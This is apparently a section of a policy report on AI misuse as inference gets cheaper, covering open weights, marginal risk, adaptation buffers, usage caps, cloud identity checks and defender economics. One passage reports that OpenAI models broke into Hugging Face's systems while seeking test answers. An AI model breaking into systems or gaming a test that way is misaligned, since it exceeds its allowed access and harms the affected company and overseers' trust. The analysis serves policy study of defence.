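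**Concentration of power.** Only 30 countries host public cloud data centres with AI chips, and the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance. Open weights let other countries adapt a model to their own languages and laws without permission from an American or Chinese company. The June order against Anthropic strengthens the case for open weights, because one government switched off a service that people all over the world were using, while a hospital running its own copy of an open model would not have lost access to that model.

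One response is to restrict only the most dangerous models. Those are usually the largest, and many countries lack the hardware to run them anyway. GLM-5.3, for example, needs at least 217 gigabytes, according to Cornelißen. The models Gomes has in mind for poorer countries are smaller and run on ordinary servers. However, developers often distil small models from large open ones, so restricting the large ones could leave fewer good small ones to download.

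**Economic and scientific benefits.** Özcan and colleagues cite estimates that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU's economy, and that open-source software contributes about 2.2 per cent of national income in the long run. They acknowledge that direct evidence for open-weight AI is limited. Most of this value would remain after a delay of a few months, but a permanent ban would destroy more of it. Security research is an exception, because defenders may need a capable model immediately.

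Ram Varadarajan of the security company Acalvio, quoted by Sivesind, shares Saxe's complaint that restrictions on American models hold back defenders more than attackers. This is a good reason to give more defenders access to restricted models, but a weaker reason to publish their weights, because publishing them would also give attackers better tools.

Gomes would allow open weights but build controls into the hardware. For example, chips could keep verifiable records of large training runs or limit unverified work. An international body similar to the one that inspects nuclear sites would oversee the system. These controls could slow an attacker who needs a large data centre, but millions of existing chips don't have them. Gomes accepts that the transition would be difficult and could threaten civil liberties.

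### How much one more open model adds

Supporters of openness often ask governments and developers to judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it would add beyond what people can already do with other models, search engines and textbooks. If an equally capable model is already available for download, withholding another one deprives honest users of some benefit and prevents almost no misuse. OpenAI used this reasoning for gpt-oss, as did Reflection AI for Beam.

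The test is sound for one release but can fail for a series, as Wallace and colleagues warned. Suppose each new model raises expected harm by 5 per cent compared with the models already available, and everyone accepts an increase of that size. After ten releases, expected harm is 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, times its original level, although no developer exceeded the limit.

Judging each release by what it adds can also fail when two companies are about to publish similar models. Each can correctly say that its own release adds nothing, because the other company's model will be available anyway. If both held back, the access path would stay closed.

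A fixed limit on absolute risk would avoid both problems. But if only one company keeps to the limit, it loses customers and may prevent very little harm, since attackers can use a competitor's model. The limit would have to bind every developer able to build a model that exceeds it, but Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that the industry had no common standard for deciding when to publish weights.

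## Policies for falling prices

Almost no policy tries to stop AI from getting cheaper to run. No single company or government could, because better algorithms, better chips and competition among sellers in several countries all lower prices. Few people would want to, since lower prices save schools and hospitals as much per token as they save fraudsters.

A government that taxed tokens to offset falling prices would have to keep raising the tax steeply. If the price of a capability fell 13-fold a year, restoring the original price would require a tax of 1,200 per cent of the new price after one year and 16,800 per cent after two. Honest customers would pay the tax, but people could avoid it by running downloaded models on their own chips.

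Restricting chips wouldn't do much more. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for a science test, better algorithms alone would still cut the price about threefold a year. Limits on computing power also miss small attacks. In Puri's comparison, ordinary jobs such as transcribing customer calls and predicting protein structures all needed more computing power than any of the fraud or propaganda campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would stop the ordinary jobs too. Such limits work better where harm grows with scale, as with mass surveillance.

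The remaining policies leave the price alone. They either strengthen defences or make it harder for one attacker to do a great deal.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner argues for putting defence first. She is responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from malicious actors by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights and strengthening safeguards. Toner agrees that terrorists might use AI to cause a catastrophe, but thinks trying to prevent access indefinitely would be ineffective and a threat to freedom.

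Toner's argument depends on what a policy targets. A rule about the most advanced models can focus on a few enormous data centres, but a rule about a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, has to cover more people every year as that capability gets cheaper. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

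Toner proposes making the most of the "adaptation buffer", the time between when a capability first appears in the best models and when it becomes widely available. This is a form of preparation time, but she includes defences that involve no AI, such as stockpiling protective equipment and planning how an economy would recover from a major cyberattack.

Better forecasts can lengthen the buffer by letting defenders start sooner, as can limited restrictions that delay the spread of a capability. If testers foresee a capability three months before it appears, and open-weight models take six months to match it, defenders have nine months to prepare. Delaying the release of the weights by two months would give them eleven.

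When an attack needs a lot of inference, defenders get more time after the access path opens, because attackers with little money have to wait for the price to fall. Defenders get no extra time if the attack needs only a few dollars of inference. Governments could plan for when attacks will become affordable if someone regularly published the price of dangerous capabilities, and AISI's cost figures for its simulated attacks are a start.

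Toner acknowledges that the approach could fail if several threats arrive at once, or if somebody discovers a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking. She also thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for AI that can help novices create known pathogens. Several open-weight models now outscore biologists on written tests, so defenders may have used up much of that time, although novices in the laboratory trial gained little from AI.

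### Adapting to capabilities that have spread

A more detailed account of defence comes from Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They separate policies that change which capabilities exist and who can use them from adaptation, which reduces the harm from capabilities that have already spread. One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write targeted scam emails and steal a company's documents. Society can respond at different points:

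- **Avoidance** makes the attempt harder or riskier. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, and governments can prosecute offenders.
- **Defence** makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff, flag suspicious emails and let only a few people open the most sensitive files.
- **Remedy** limits the damage afterwards. The company can keep some false documents on its servers, so that a thief or buyer doesn't know which to trust.

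Price affects how strong defenses need to be. If cheaper inference led to ten times as many scam emails, measures that halved both the success rate and the average loss per successful scam would still leave total losses two and a half times as high as before.

Adaptation can also be slow. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act against smoking after the harm was widely understood. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan explain in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that governments prefer restricting AI companies to building better defences. The executive branch can restrict a company on its own, while better defences need legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies.

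Kapoor and Narayanan favour investing in defence because a restriction relies on a single chokepoint. If a breakthrough made models much cheaper to train, the restriction could fail suddenly, and the damage would be greater if nobody had prepared.

### Finding the danger first

Pilz and colleagues argue that the largest developers have a special responsibility because they usually reach new capabilities first. These developers should test their models for dangerous abilities, warn governments and use their lead to build defences. They can also afford to run many more copies of a model than a small attacker can, which helps even when their model is only slightly better.

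Governments might have to require developers to share information and pay them to build defensive tools, since developers may not do either unprompted. New legal powers might be necessary too. For example, a program that protects a power company's network may need permission to act without waiting for human approval, and protecting people from AI-written manipulation could mean monitoring their private messages.

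Anthropic put much of this advice into practice with Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. The model also helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

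The advice is harder to follow for capabilities that give attackers a lasting advantage. For these, Heim and Pilz want governments to act early and prepare ways to delay their spread, including tighter control of computing power.

### Limiting how much one attacker can do

**Usage limits.** When inference is expensive, an attacker's budget limits the number of runs. As prices fall, a developer can replace some of that limit by capping each account's usage. Suppose an attacker wants a million runs and the developer allows 1,000 per account. If a fake account costs $5, the attacker must spend $5,000 on accounts, however cheap the tokens are. If stricter identity checks raise the cost of a fake account to $50, the total rises to $50,000.

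The distillation campaigns against Claude show that large networks of fake accounts can get around such caps. Two months after reporting the campaigns, Anthropic began checking passports and selfies, according to Didit's *KYC in the LLM Era*. Didit sells identity checks, so it has an interest in presenting them as necessary. Caps also don't stop people who need only a few answers or who run their own copy of a model.

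**Checks by cloud providers.** An attacker who rents chips to run an open-weight model has to go through a cloud provider. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require these companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. Providers already measure each customer's use to bill for it, and GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* notes that providers can restrict or shut off access at any time.

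The United States has moved slowly. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, from January 2024, would require cloud companies to identify their customers, but a policy archive still lists it as a proposal. A narrower rule in the Federal Register (2026) sets conditions for exporting certain AI chips to China, including that the final recipient must check its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

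These measures suit large training runs better than attacks. Someone who rents eight chips for ten hours looks like any small business, and Puri's comparison suggests that the amount of computing wouldn't identify a fraudster. A host that sells output by the token could learn more by monitoring requests, but no host blocked the work when Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox. Identity records would still help the police after an attack and might deter people who fear being traced, but they don't cover models run on home computers.

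**Raising other costs.** Costs unrelated to AI don't fall when inference gets cheaper. If stricter controls on bulk messaging added a tenth of a cent to the cost of each scam message, a fraudster who takes $500 from each victim would need two victims per million messages to cover the extra $1,000, even if inference were free. If the controls added one cent per message, the fraudster would need 20. Charities and businesses that send bulk messages might also have to pay more.

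For biological weapons, Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening DNA orders. Both measures work regardless of which model an attacker used or what it cost, as long as suppliers apply them. Attackers may ask a model to help them get past screening, so Kapoor and Narayanan recommend having trusted experts look for gaps first.

### Does cheaper inference help both sides equally?

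Some people think price cuts favour defenders, even though an attacker and a defender who use the same service pay the same price per token. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives the falling cost of leading models as one reason why "the open-model threat is not as large as it appears".

Tabarrok doesn't say whether the threat is to security or to the leading companies' business. The argument is strong for business, because customers have less reason to switch to an open-weight model if a closed one is just as cheap. It also partly applies to security, because honest users would stay on monitored services and defenders could afford better models. But an attacker banned from those services gains nothing from their price cuts and can still use the open-weight model.

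Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 is often cited in favour of open models. OpenAI's models had broken into its systems while looking for answers to a test (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending stolen passwords or other sensitive data to an outside company.

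Hugging Face's problem was access, not price. At the average rates in AISI's network tests, an analysis using 10,000 tokens per event, or 170 million in total, would have cost roughly $145 with Opus 4.6 and $78 with GLM-5.2. According to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, supporters of open models used the incident to urge US policymakers to treat open weights as strategic infrastructure. But closed developers could also solve the access problem by approving defenders in advance. Anthropic already lets verified security professionals work without some of its safeguards.

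Kapoor and Narayanan offer broader evidence that cheap tools can favour defence. Programs that automatically search software for flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Yet they came to be used mainly for defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test.

Defenders have to fix flaws as well as find them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, whose maintainers had fixed 629, or about 12 per cent. Some reports were recent, and Anthropic may not know about every fix. VulnCheck, a security company, found discrepancies in the published data, though it considers the tools very useful. Still, Anthropic wrote in May that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

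Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and finding one costs either an attacker or a defender $1,000 of inference. Repairing it costs the defender another $2,000 of labour, while exploiting it costs the attacker another $1,000 of inference. Each attempted attack targets one of the original 100 flaws at random and fails if the defender has repaired it.

| | At first | Inference ten times cheaper | Inference and repairs ten times cheaper |
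|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's cost per flaw | $3,000 | $2,100 | $300 |
| Flaws repaired for $150,000 | 50 | 71 | All 100 |
| Attacker's attempts for $2,000 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 50% | 97% | 0% |

The last row gives the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Cheaper inference helps the attacker more at first because inference is the attacker's whole cost but only a third of the defender's. The attacker also needs only one unrepaired flaw. Cheaper inference helps the defender more if repairs become cheap enough for the defender to fix every flaw.

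That may already be happening in some companies. Customers of Anthropic's security tool used Opus 4.7 to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were this fast largely because they were repairing their own code, whereas open-source projects often depend on volunteers.

A security fix protects users only once they install it. CyberScoop reports that the more than 13,000 organisations Verizon studied in 2025 had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on a US government list of flaws already used in attacks, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. The median time to fully fix a flaw rose from 32 days to 43.

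If an attacker needs 30 days to build an exploit and an organisation takes 43 days to install the fix, the organisation is exposed for 13 days. If AI cuts the attacker's work to two days, the exposure lasts 41 days. Verizon's data end in October 2025, as CPO Magazine notes, so the AI advances of 2026 didn't cause the low repair rate. Organisations were already falling behind as the number of critical flaws to fix rose by half.

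Some harms have no cheap defence. A model might help someone design a pathogen in a few hours, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. Puri doubts that even a large advantage in computing power would make up for this. Toner's suggestions include vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, which governments would have to fund years before an attack.

Cheaper inference helps defenders and attackers who spend most of their money on inference and can act quickly on the results. A software company that updates its customers' programs automatically may gain more than its attackers do. A hospital with old equipment and no security team probably won't, even though it pays the same price per token.

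### The two kinds of diffusion compared

The measures against new access paths mostly depend on a few developers and governments. The measures that still work after prices fall need many more organisations to act, but some of them last longer.

| Diffusion | Lever | Who must act | How long it works | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access-path | Limit a closed model to vetted users | Its developer | Until another path offers the same capability, often within months | A comparable model or a stolen account |
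| Access-path | Delay or withhold open weights | Every developer with a comparable model | Until one of them publishes | A single release |
| Access-path | Filter the training data | Developers, before training | Until someone teaches the model the missing subject | Retraining, supplied documents or an unfiltered model |
| Access-path | Protect weights from theft | Developers and data centres | Until an open-weight model catches up | Insiders and state agencies |
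| Access-path | Slow rival developers | Governments and leading developers | Probably months | Smuggled chips, fake accounts and cheaper training |
| Price-driven | Cap use and check identities | Developers of closed models | While attackers need those models | Large numbers of fake accounts, or downloaded models |
| Price-driven | Check cloud customers | Cloud providers and governments | While attackers have to rent chips | Small jobs, careless hosts and home computers |
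| Price-driven | Raise costs unrelated to AI | Messaging companies, banks and DNA suppliers | Indefinitely, if they keep up the controls | Suppliers that skip the checks |
| Both | Repair and update software | Software makers and users | Permanently, for each flaw they fix | Slow updates and new flaws |
| Both | Prepare for biological attacks | Governments and health services | As long as funding continues | A pathogen that spreads faster than the response |
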